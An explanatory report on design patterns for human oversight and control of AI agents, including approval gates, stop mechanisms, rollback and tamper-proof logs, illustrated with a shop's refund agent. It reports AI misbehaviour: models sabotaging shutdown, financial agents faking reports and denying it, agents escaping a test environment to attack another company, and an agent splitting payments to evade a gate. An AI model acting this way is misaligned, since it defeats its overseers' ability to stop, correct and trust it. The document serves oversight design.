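# Design patterns for human control and oversight of AI systems, and the evidence for them

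## What human oversight is and what a design pattern is

Human oversight of an AI system means that people are assigned to monitor the system and intervene in it to reduce the risk of harm. Laws and company policies often require it. For instance, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Engineers must still decide what to build to meet such a requirement, for example a button that halts the system or a screen on which someone approves each action. Software engineers record such solutions as design patterns. A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, described with its context, how it works and its drawbacks.

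### Overseers and agents

The definition of oversight is a shortened version of the one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), which grew out of a seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Oversight in this sense is deliberate, so an organisation has to appoint and train people for it, and a colleague who happens to notice an odd result doesn't count. Oversight also includes intervention, which may mean correcting one output, halting the process, escalating a case or having developers retrain the system. The overseer is the person who monitors and may intervene, and may or may not also use the system. In one of the paper's examples, emergency doctors use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses.

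An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, under limited direct supervision. The tools include memory, web browsers and a computer interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an inventory of agents on the market, requires an agent to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, given a general description of the task rather than step-by-step instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. Under that definition, anyone who wants oversight of an agent has to add it to a product that people value partly because it works without oversight.

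An online shop might use an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a "refund agent" in its list of tools. The guide separates data tools, which fetch information (a query to a transaction database), from action tools, which change something (an email to a customer, an updated record). The shop's agent needs both, but their risks differ because the agent can redo a mistaken lookup, while €900 paid to a fraudster may be gone. BABL AI's summary of the guide, *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, gives large refunds as an example of a decision that an agent should pass to a person, who in this shop is a clerk.

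### In the loop and on the loop

Suppose the agent proposes an €80 refund while the clerk is at lunch. If the software needs her approval, the customer waits. If it instead pays unless she objects within ten minutes, the customer has the money before she is back, even though the two screens might look almost the same.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base a taxonomy on this difference. They define a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and they call this position a gate. A human is on the loop if the system produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. They call this position a switch. They point out that an influential scale of automation levels treats the distinction as only a small increase in automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level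 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action.

Calling a whole product "human-in-the-loop" is not very informative, because a person's role can differ from one decision to the next. A shop may require a clerk to approve refunds above €100 and let the agent pay smaller ones by itself. The clerk is then in the loop for the large refunds and on the loop for the small ones. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that requires the driver to confirm lane changes but reroutes around traffic automatically.

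Correction from outside can come at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three:

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before the particular output takes effect. The clerk watches refunds as they come up and cancels a suspicious one. Elapsed time does not matter, so a batch that waits until evening and then goes out unless she strikes an item still counts.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews what the system has done and changes what it will do next. On Friday the clerk reads the week's log, notices that several customers sent the same photograph of a broken vase, and has the agent's instructions changed.
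- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits before the system runs, for example a ceiling of €50 per refund. Baum and Laux count this as correction only if the person can inspect the results and revise the limits later. A choice that nobody can revisit is simply part of the design.

They suggest that anticipatory correction may still work for agents that act too fast or too often for anyone to follow. Their argument is structural, and they offer no test of it.

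Recovering a refund that has already been paid fits this scheme awkwardly, because asynchronous correction, as they define it, changes future behaviour but not the finished decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists reversing faulty decisions among the ordinary ways an overseer influences a system. Engineers call this a rollback, and for an agent that changes files or moves money, it may matter more than being able to object beforehand.

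Baum and Laux also make the stricter claim that human oversight in the legal sense is always on the loop. They require the overseer to be systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce risk substantially. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every refund, and does so without looking, is part of the refund process but does not oversee it. This matters because approval prompts are an obvious feature to build. OpenAI's developer documentation *Guardrails and human review* describes approvals as the human-in-the-loop path, in which the agent's run pauses until someone approves or rejects an action, such as cancelling a customer's order. If Baum and Laux are right, adding that pause does not by itself provide oversight.

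The importance of this distinction is debatable. Baum and Laux propose their taxonomy as a way to use the words well, and they deliberately did not survey how others use them. They also allow one person to hold both positions. The clerk who approves refunds can watch for suspicious runs of claims and have the authority to shut the agent off, although Baum and Laux expect the two roles to interfere with each other and would prefer a second, independent person at a higher level. It would be odd to leave approval gates out of a discussion of oversight because of a definition, but software can have an approval gate without anyone overseeing anything.

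### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identify four conditions that a person must meet to reduce it reliably. A designer can fail to provide for any one of them.

The person needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a cancel button on the refund screen that stays active for only half a second before the bank accepts the payment.

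Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would avert it. Existing agents have often failed to give users this knowledge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even a short, routine-looking command can run a script with anything inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, which leave the user more or less guessing. The shop's equivalent would be a box that showed an order number and two buttons, but not the customer's email or the amount.

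The third condition is self-control, which means the overseer must be able to decide on an action and carry it through. This takes attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The clerk's mind would probably wander too while watching a live feed of refunds that are nearly all correct.

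Finally, the person has to want to reduce the risk, which Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. If a shop demands a written report for every refund the clerk rejects, she has a reason to approve refunds. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that when such reports are required, people who expect to have no good explanation for an override may let the output stand.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A clerk whose stop button does not work therefore does not deserve blame for the refund she failed to stop, regardless of her job description.

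The four conditions describe the overseer's situation, whereas Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. An overseer who meets all four conditions may still miss things. Sterz and colleagues also deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", since that varies by setting. So the conditions are useful for finding out why a design will fail, but not for predicting how many wrong refunds a shop's overseer will catch with a particular screen.

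Research on human oversight often discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, because people rely on the suggestion instead of looking for information themselves. Sterz and colleagues note that this is most likely with systems that usually perform well, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

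Approval fatigue occurs when people who must approve many requests pay less attention to them and begin approving them routinely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file.

### What a design pattern is

The idea of a design pattern comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who described recurring problems in towns and buildings and, for each, the core of a solution that builders could apply many times without producing the same building twice. Software designers later adopted the idea. EuroPLoP's *About Patterns*, a page from the European conference on software patterns, lists what a good pattern should contain: the context in which it applies, the problem and the conflicting pressures behind it, the solution, and the consequences,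 including new problems the solution creates. Authors usually add known uses, which are real projects that have adopted the solution.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) writes out the approval gate in roughly this form. Its solution sorts every action the agent proposes into one of three groups: rules block some actions outright, other rules let low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Applied to the shop, with invented thresholds, the pattern looks like this:

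| Part of the pattern | Approval gate for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Context | An agent can pay out money, and a clerk has time to look at some of the payments |
| Problem | With too many requests the clerk clicks through them; with too few, money leaves that nobody can recover |
| Solution | The software blocks refunds to a card that did not pay for the order, pays refunds under €20 for lost parcels, and holds the rest for the clerk |
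| Consequences | Customers wait when the clerk is away; crude rules send her harmless cases, and fine-grained rules need constant maintenance |
| Known uses | Permission settings in Claude Code; the approval pause in OpenAI's tools for developers |

A principle such as "keep humans in control" differs from a pattern because it names no mechanism or drawbacks, so it is hard to see what would count as breaking it. A shop with an approval gate can claim to follow the principle, and so can a shop with a ten-minute veto window, although the money moves only if someone approves in the first case and unless someone objects in the second. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, complain that principles without further guidance leave practitioners with little beyond "truisms", and Gaube and colleagues still call the steps for implementing oversight "opaque". Fowler (2003),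 in *Patterns*, argues that a pattern needs a how and a when, and that the useful question is when one would not use it. That question has no clear answer for "keep humans in control", but it does for the approval gate, which is unsuitable, for example, when requests arrive faster than anyone can read them or when a delay would itself do harm.

Oversight patterns come at two levels. An architectural pattern concerns how software components are arranged and pass control to one another. In the shop, it might give the payment password only to the gate, so the agent cannot pay anyone directly. An interface pattern concerns what the overseer sees and can do on the screen. It might show the customer's email beside the order and the amount, with buttons to approve, edit or reject. A flaw at either level can undermine oversight even if the other level is well designed. The agent might bypass the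 screen by reaching the payment service another way, or the clerk might be unable to tell what she is approving.

Patterns may also be limited in what they can do at either level. Sterz and colleagues map a list of factors onto their four conditions, and the technical design features on the list support only causal power or epistemic access. Self-control and fitting intentions depend in their scheme on things like training, motivation and job design. That seems a little too strict, because the number of requests the clerk receives in an hour is a design decision and surely affects her attention. But software can't fix a bonus scheme that rewards her for approving requests.

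### What the evidence must answer

The first question about any pattern is whether it exists outside the paper that proposes it. Product documentation can settle that, and known uses are the same kind of evidence. EuroPLoP's page describes known uses as empirical evidence that a solution has worked in actual projects, which claims more than they show. If a shop has run an approval gate for a year, we know that the gate can be built and that people can work with it, but not how many bad refunds it stopped.

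The next question is whether the pattern works as built. Engineers can test this, or sometimes prove it, without involving a clerk. For example, they can check whether "reject" prevents the payment and what pressing stop does when half of a refund has gone through.

The hardest question is whether people catch more errors with the pattern than without it, and figures from normal use rarely answer it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic, which is arguing for its own automated alternative, takes this as a sign that review can become a habit, but it concedes that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, even a perfectly attentive user might approve 97% of them.

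*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) has somewhat better data, on people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, they approved more and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper favours habituation as the explanation, because reviewers whose trust had merely grown with good experience should have kept inspecting as closely as before, but it cannot rule out that some of the reduced effort was rational. Neither figure measures how many faulty requests got through. Measuring that for the shop would require mixing refund requests known to be faulty with ordinary ones and comparing how many the clerk stops with and without the gate.

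## Architectural patterns in published catalogues

The refund agent's language model only produces text. An ordinary program reads that text and calls the payment service. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article about halting AI systems, gives the example of a model that requests an email, which goes out only if the program that holds the account sends it. Architectural patterns for oversight mostly act on this program, because its owner can restrict what it does regardless of what the model writes.

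Some of these patterns come from the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, which Lu and colleagues compiled at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Others have precedents in older engineering, such as systems for stopping trains and chemical plants.

### Approval gate

Suppose a customer writes that his €240 coffee machine arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund him. In the shop, an approval gate could work like this:

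1. The program receives the agent's request to pay €240 on the order and compares it with the shop's rules. The amount is above the limit, so the program does not forward the request.
2. The program saves the state of the case: the exact request, the emails, the order record and the point the agent had reached. The server may restart while the clerk is at lunch, and a pause that existed only in memory would be lost.
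3. The request appears on the clerk's screen together with the evidence for it.
4. The agent does nothing more on this case, though it can carry on with other customers.
5. If the clerk approves, the program reloads the case and sends the request she saw. If she changes the amount to €120, the program sends that instead and informs the agent, which would otherwise tell the customer to expect €240. If she rejects the request, the agent receives the refusal and her reason.

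The facts may change while the request waits. A colleague may have refunded the same order by phone, so the program should check the order again before it pays. It should also give each request a unique number, so that the payment service treats a second click on "approve" as a repeat, not a second refund. The approval has to apply to the stored request, because the clerk has not seen any new request the agent writes after she approves.

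An agent can also get around a rejection. If it may pay up to €100 without approval, it could respond to a refusal of €240 by making three payments of €80. The rule in step 1 therefore has to apply to the total paid on an order.

If the clerk never answers, the program can reject the request after a set time, pass it to someone else, or pay. If it pays, the gate becomes a veto window, and the clerk is on the loop rather than in it. Railways settled a similar question in the nineteenth century. When a train stalled, its crew clipped small explosive charges to the rail behind it to warn the next driver. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, under which a driver who heard the explosion and then saw no signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal. Treating silence as a refusal seems right for large refunds too, since a late refund mostly loses the shop some goodwill.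 It would be wrong for an agent that asks permission to block a stolen card, because waiting is more dangerous than acting.

### Mode switcher

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, an entry in the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, lets a user or operator turn the AI component of a system on and off while the system is in use. The architect normally decides whether to use AI at a given decision point, but with the switcher the operator decides. The entry also describes an intermediate option, in which the AI component makes decisions but an expert approves or overrides them before the system carries them out. The shop could have three settings: the agent pays refunds on its own, the agent proposes them and the clerk decides, or the clerk handles them without the agent.

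The third setting works only if there is something to switch to. CSIRO lists this as a drawback because the quality of decisions then depends on the non-AI parts of the system. A shop that has dismissed its refund staff and deleted the old refund form can still turn the agent off, but its customers will stop getting refunds. Perez wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments.

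Someone also has to take over the cases that are open when the operator switches the agent off. If the agent promised a refund on Monday and the shop turned it off on Tuesday, the clerk needs to know about the promise. She can check the state saved at the approval gate to see what the agent had done and what it was about to do. The on-screen controls for interrupting an agent and taking over are a matter of interface design.

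The entry's known uses are all vehicles: Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus that changes to manual driving when the staff member on board brakes. Braking therefore makes the minibus safer and transfers control at the same time. CSIRO also warns that the pattern may be problematic in systems that run in real time or nearly so. A moving car is clearly such a system, but the entry does not reconcile the warning with its examples. CSIRO attributes the problem to people repeatedly switching the AI on and off, which may affect performance, and does not discuss how long a driver needs to become ready to drive.

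Besides the switch, the pattern includes a guard that activates the AI component only under preset conditions, a fallback that restores the state from before a decision, and a channel for complaints. In the shop, the guard might restrict the agent to orders from the past year. These parts need different software, and a shop with only an on/off button could still claim to use the pattern.

CSIRO lists the benefits as more trust, more user autonomy and a better chance to contest decisions. It does not list a reduction in harm, and more trust could even increase harm. If the switch reassures the clerk, she may check the agent's refunds less carefully.

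### Stop mechanism

CSIRO compares the mode switcher to a kill switch that shuts the AI component down immediately. Stopping an agent immediately in the middle of a task can create a new problem. Suppose a refund has three steps: the agent marks the order as refunded, instructs the payment service, and emails the customer. If the clerk stops it after the first step, the shop's books show a refund that never happened. If she stops it after the instruction has gone out but before the reply arrives, nobody in the shop knows whether the €240 has been paid. An agent that restarts and tries again may then pay twice.

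Letting the agent finish its current step avoids some of this. But if that step is a batch of 4,000 mistaken refunds, the clerk wants to prevent it.

Machinery standards, as Perez notes, distinguish a stop that cuts the power at once from a controlled stop that cuts it only after the machine has halted. Escalators can have both an emergency stop and a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which keeps riders from pitching forward. A refund agent could also have both. With the ordinary stop, the program starts nothing new, completes or reverses the current refund, and confirms the result with the payment service. The emergency stop withdraws the agent's access to the payment service, and people reconcile the accounts later. The clerk should use the emergency stop if the next minute of payments is likely to cost more than reconciling the accounts.

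A stopped system is not necessarily safe. Perez recounts the 2013 accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the town, relying partly on hand brakes and partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Canadian and American regulators later issued orders on how railways must secure a stopped train.

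The AI Act's stop-button clause calls for a halt in a safe state but doesn't define "safe state", so the designer has to. For the shop, a safe state might mean that no payment has an unknown outcome, no scheduled task will restart the agent, the agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) no longer work, and a named person is responsible for each open case.

Stopping an agent also involves a choice of place. Perez identifies six sites. Four of them are relevant to the shop:

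| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New refund requests | Requests the program has already issued | The model provider |
| The connection to the payment service | Payments through that connection | The program may retry or find another route, such as store credit | The shop |
| The server that runs the agent's program | That copy of the program | The program, if it starts again elsewhere | The shop or its cloud operator |
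| The servers that run the model | The model's answers | The program, with payment calls already under way | The model provider |

The other two sites are the processors and the power supply. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs and does not reverse completed payments. None of the six sites can be used to stop everything, and the shop controls at most two of them. If the program has no other way to pay, the connection to the payment service is probably the best place for the shop's emergency stop, because the money goes through it.

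The clerk could also tell the agent to stop, but this is a poor substitute. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above what the user types, made most of the models more likely to resist.

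These were artificial situations. On a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, Perez classed only two as a system resisting an attempt to stop it, one of them a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

An agent can also obey a false command to stop. In a case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. So the shop has reason not to rely on its agent to stop itself, since the agent might ignore a genuine command or obey a false one. Separate software should check who is giving the command and then carry it out.

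### Stops without an overseer

Perez argues that stopping is a separate problem from oversight. It is narrower because a stop is a fail-safe for when the ordinary safeguards have failed, whereas oversight includes continuous supervision. It is also broader, since a stop need not involve a human. Sometimes the safest design is a machine that stops itself and then calls a person, or one that overrules the person, as certified flight-control systems already do. Perez concludes that oversight is the wrong starting point for a law on stopping, because it requires a human even where the human is the least reliable part of the system.

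He gives examples of people failing to intervene. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time. In February 2026 a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. People overseeing an agent that trades or makes payments have far less time to act than the riders had. In one of the article's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

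There is also a good case for a human trigger, and much of the material for it is in the same article. An automatic stop responds only to conditions defined in advance. A rule in the shop might halt payments after twenty refunds in ten minutes, but it would not stop the agent from emailing customers to apologise for a product recall that never took place. An employee who read one of those emails would notice the error. Automatic stops are also software, which attackers can reach. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

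For agents that control physical equipment, Perez proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. His example is a child alone in a kitchen with an overheating oven that an agent controls. People can also get better at using such controls. After the death in the Boston area, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that the campaign was the reason, but they are a reason not to assume that people will always fail to act.

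The incident data could also be read as favouring human triggers. Perez had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and settled many of the disputed cases himself. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from institutions: companies withdrew their products, agencies and courts issued orders, and providers cut off access. The other 32 were real-time technical stops.

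However, these figures provide little evidence about a clerk who can stop a system by pressing a button. In a typical institutional stop, Microsoft managers took the chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it had begun to post racist messages and the damage was public. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it would seldom include a stop that quietly prevented harm. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved agentic systems, and two-thirds of those incidents were cases of physical harm, which is mostly a different problem from handling refunds.

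A more recent episode doesn't fit either side neatly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team and the company's own agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The people and software that stopped the attack belonged to the company being attacked and had no role in overseeing OpenAI's agents.

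The shop can have the program halt payments when they exceed a limit and also let any employee halt them, with neither able to block the other. The drawback is false alarms. Perez mentions a British train operator that recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its emergency alarms in one year. A needless pause in refunds does little harm, so it makes sense to let any employee trigger one. This would make less sense in a chemical plant, where a shutdown carried out in the wrong sequence can cause the chemical release it was supposed to prevent. California's refinery rules accordingly let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge order one.

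Restarting an agent is a separate decision from stopping it. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American regulators let each aircraft fly again only once its operator had completed specified corrections. The shop could adopt a small version of this rule by letting anyone stop the agent but allowing only a named person to restart it, after finding out what went wrong.

### Rollback and irreversible actions

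Stopping an AI system, even perfectly, does not undo what it has already done. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping and lists sent messages, placed orders and payments, and changed records. Rollback can undo some of these actions. CSIRO describes a fallback mechanism that returns the system to its state before it carried out the AI's decision.

This works well for data that the shop controls. If the agent has wrongly marked an order as refunded, the program can restore the old entry, as long as it kept a copy. Restoring the whole database to Tuesday's version would also erase every order that customers placed on Wednesday, so the program needs to record the agent's changes one by one and reverse only those. Reversing an entry does not undo actions already taken because of it, such as the warehouse sending a replacement.

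Software cannot unsend an email or make a fraudster return €900. The shop can only take a new action that compensates for the old one, such as sending a correction or asking the bank to recover the money, and this may fail. Compensation and rollback are easy to confuse in a requirements document, where both may appear as "undo".

A designer can instead delay when an action becomes final. Perez recommends that the law require such a delay for certain actions. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settlement, a deleted file would stay recoverable, and a message would wait for release. He would limit the requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. In the shop, the program could hold large refunds until the next morning. It should also hold the confirmation email, so that the customer doesn't receive a written promise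 before the clerk has had a chance to object.

Putting the least reversible step last also helps. If the agent checks the photograph, updates the record and drafts the email before it pays, most of the work can still be reversed when a problem comes to light. An approval gate just before the payment lets the clerk decide at the last point where she can refuse with almost no loss. Formal analyses have addressed the separate question of whether that decision is worth her time.

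### Logging for later review

Gates handle actions one at a time, and stops halt them all at once. Some problems become visible only over many actions. For example, forty €15 refunds for late parcels to the same address stand out, even though each looks normal on its own. Perez considers this kind of drift, in which each step looks sensible, more common in realistic settings than outright resistance. He cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average three to four steps before they occurred. A person or monitor needs a log to find such patterns.

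For each refund, a useful log would contain the agent's request, the rule the program applied, what the clerk saw and decided, what the program sent to the payment service, and the service's reply. If a bad refund gets through, the shop can use the record of what the clerk saw to find out whether she overlooked a warning or never received one, since each problem needs a different fix.

The agent should not be able to write or change these entries. Perez describes tests in which financial agents under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. A log written by the agent would be worthless in such a case. The program that forwards the payments can write the log instead, and the shop can compare it with the bank's statement, which the agent cannot alter. Perez also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test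 whether they can restore them.

Lu and colleagues include a "RAI black box" (RAI stands for responsible AI) and a "global view auditor" among their patterns for operating infrastructure. Neither replaces the person who reads the log. An overseer learns from a log after the event, and can do little with that knowledge without rollback or some authority to change the agent's instructions.

### How researchers compiled the catalogues

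Lu and colleagues reviewed literature rather than observing overseers at work. Their review covered academic papers and "grey" literature, such as company and government publications, up to 31 July 2022. They kept 205 academic and 69 grey items and sorted the solutions they found into three groups. Governance patterns are for regulators, managers and teams, and include risk committees and training. Process patterns concern how developers work, for example how they write requirements. Product patterns, such as the mode switcher, become part of the system itself. Readers looking for oversight software can therefore skip much of the catalogue.

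Two features of the search limited what it could find. It ended before the current generation of language-model agents came to market, which may help explain why the mode switcher's known uses are cars and a bus. Its terms for responsible AI came from Australia's eight AI ethics principles. The terms include "safety", "accountability" and "contestability", but not "oversight", "control" or "intervention", so the search could easily have missed a good stop mechanism that its designers described in plain engineering language.

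In *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems*, Heiland, Hauser and Bogner (2023) searched more broadly for any pattern used in software with AI components. They selected 51 sources from 2,961 search results and a round of following citations, and extracted 70 patterns. Of these, 36 were traditional software patterns adapted to AI, and 34 were new.

The article describes 14 of the 70 patterns, and none of the 14 has a person decide on individual outputs while the system is running. The closest is a rule-based safeguard, in which fixed rules determine what happens to a model's prediction. In another pattern, a person manually starts the release of new software, but that decision applies to a whole version rather than a single case. The other 56 patterns are in an online repository and may include more that support human oversight. However, the 14 include the most frequently mentioned patterns in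 the collection, which are about layers, pipelines and servers.

Many of the entries also fall short of what the word "pattern" implies. Heiland and colleagues accepted a pattern if a source gave its name, the problem and the solution, even without a known use or a list of drawbacks. Forty-two of the 70 appeared in only one source, and they concede that some may not count as true patterns yet, because a pattern is supposed to come from several existing solutions that work. The article prints ten entries in full, and four of them, including the rule-based safeguard, have no example.

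Other catalogues cover human involvement in more depth. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, which dates from 2023 and appeared in IEEE Software in 2024, contains ten patterns. In some, people label the data a model learns from, and in others they receive a model's recommendation and make the decision. Only the second kind resembles the clerk's work, although the model there only advises.

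With agents, people review actions rather than predictions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions at its approval gate by damage and reversibility, which hardly matter for a recommendation that a person may ignore. *Human in the loop* (Gerlach, 2026), an entry in a library for practitioners, describes a simpler pattern in which a person approves or rejects every decision, and recommends it for high-risk tasks such as medical diagnoses and financial approvals. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2025), which shares some authors with the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, collects architectural patterns for agents that run on large general-purpose models. Catalogues have therefore begun to cover agents, but the inclusion of a pattern is not evidence that it works.

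A known use in a catalogue establishes little more than that someone has built the solution. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, counts as a known use of the mode switcher because drivers can turn its features off and override them. Perez's incident data include a driver who died in 2016 when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, and in 2023 the American safety regulator had about two million Teslas updated with extra driver monitoring and restrictions on the Autosteer feature. The switch may still have prevented many other crashes, but the catalogue entry contains no evidence either way. Heiland and colleagues suggest practitioner surveys and controlled experiments as future work on the importance and effects of their patterns.

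## Interface patterns found in AI agents in use

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined what the interfaces of 22 AI agents let users see and do. They were looking for features that regulators could require, much as several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They argue that rules about the interface also force changes to the software behind it. For example, a developer who has to offer a working pause button must build an agent that can pause.

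Each system had to meet four criteria:

- The public could use it, or at least read detailed documentation or watch a demonstration.
- It had a graphical or command-line interface through which the user could keep interacting with it.
- It worked through at least two action steps.
- It used outside tools to do things that a language model cannot do alone.

The 22 systems include commercial products such as Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and OpenAI's Operator, which worked in a web browser. But nine are research prototypes from academic papers, and people who wrote the analysis helped build at least two of those, Cocoa and CowPilot.

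Three of the authors divided up the work and used a method called visual thematic analysis. They read the papers, watched the demonstrations and tried the systems where possible. They took screenshots of interface elements, labelled each with its function, and grouped similar ones on a shared board. After weekly discussions they condensed the groups into six patterns. They describe these patterns as a starting point and do not count how many of the 22 systems contain each one.

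### Following and interrupting an agent

One of the six patterns is an action trace, which Feng and colleagues call "visible thoughts, plans, and actions". The user sees the agent's steps and stated reasons in the chat, beside the cursor or next to the item the agent is working on, and can follow them live or read them afterwards. Some systems also show a plan in advance and let the user edit it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operated its own virtual computer, showed its reasoning along with a trace of all its activity, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

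The reasoning stated in a trace may not match the process that produced the action. The shop's agent might write that it approved a refund because the photograph showed a broken vase, when it would have refused a less angry customer who sent an identical photograph. The clerk would find the explanation convincing and not learn that the customer's anger had affected the decision. The list of actions is more reliable, provided ordinary software records it rather than the model. Feng and colleagues also point out that too little detail in a trace hides problems and too much overwhelms the reader. Experiments can test whether people catch errors by reading traces.

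Another pattern lets the user interrupt the agent, by pausing or stopping it, or take over and do the work directly. Operator's users took control by moving the mouse over the virtual browser, while ChatGPT agent had a menu option for taking over. In Cocoa, a research assistant, a switch beside each step of a plan assigns that step to the agent or the user. This lets the user take over only part of a task. The clerk, for example, could write the email to an upset customer herself and leave the rest of the case to the agent.

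Takeover, like any stop, can leave actions half-finished, and the person who steps in must also get oriented. The design studio IF includes stopping and takeover in its pattern catalogue and warns that the moment of takeover can increase risk and that users may need to retrace steps to a point before the failure. Its examples include London Underground lines where trains run automatically and the driver takes manual control if the automation fails. IF also expects takeover to keep employees' skills from fading, but the catalogue offers no evidence for this. It seems plausible for people who take over regularly, but a driver who takes over once a year may get little practice.

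Watch mode applies only in sensitive places, such as a bank's website or an email account. There, the user must supervise the agent directly, and the agent collects less information. Operator and ChatGPT agent normally took regular screenshots as they worked, but paused them in watch mode. Watch mode is thus meant both to catch the agent's mistakes and to keep private data away from it. These aims could conflict if the screenshots also serve as the record for later review, because the record would have a gap where the risk was greatest.

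Feng and colleagues see two further weaknesses. First, the software has to recognise sensitive pages, and it will leave the user unprotected if it misses them or interrupt her constantly if it is too cautious. Second, requiring someone to watch doesn't make them pay attention. The paper compares this with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, although they may still be distracted.

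When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asked permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. OpenAI was more cautious on its help page, where it advised users to keep monitoring the agent because its safeguards, including watch mode, did not eliminate all risks. According to the AI Agent Index, the agent could in some cases continue when it asked for feedback and the user didn't reply, so a user who had stepped away from the computer was at best on the loop in those cases.

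ChatGPT agent is no longer available, according to Spur, a company that sells customer-service software. OpenAI replaced it with ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026. OpenAI says the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work does not sign in to websites, accept passwords or complete payments, and that the task stops if a site requires any of these. The browser therefore stays out of the user's bank account instead of asking her to watch while it works there. This limit works even if nobody is paying attention, but it also prevents the browser from paying a bill. For some tasks, ChatGPT may instead use a connected app, where the browser's limits do not protect the user.

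### Rules, memory and sandboxes

Feng and colleagues also found agents that let users write their own permission policy, specifying how the agent should carry out consequential actions and when it must ask first. These rules override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions, such as Cursor's auto-run. But rules are often ambiguous. If the clerk writes "ask me about large refunds", the agent has to decide whether €95 is large. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent may learn to nudge users towards approval, and that someone may add a malicious rule that disables the agent's safeguards.

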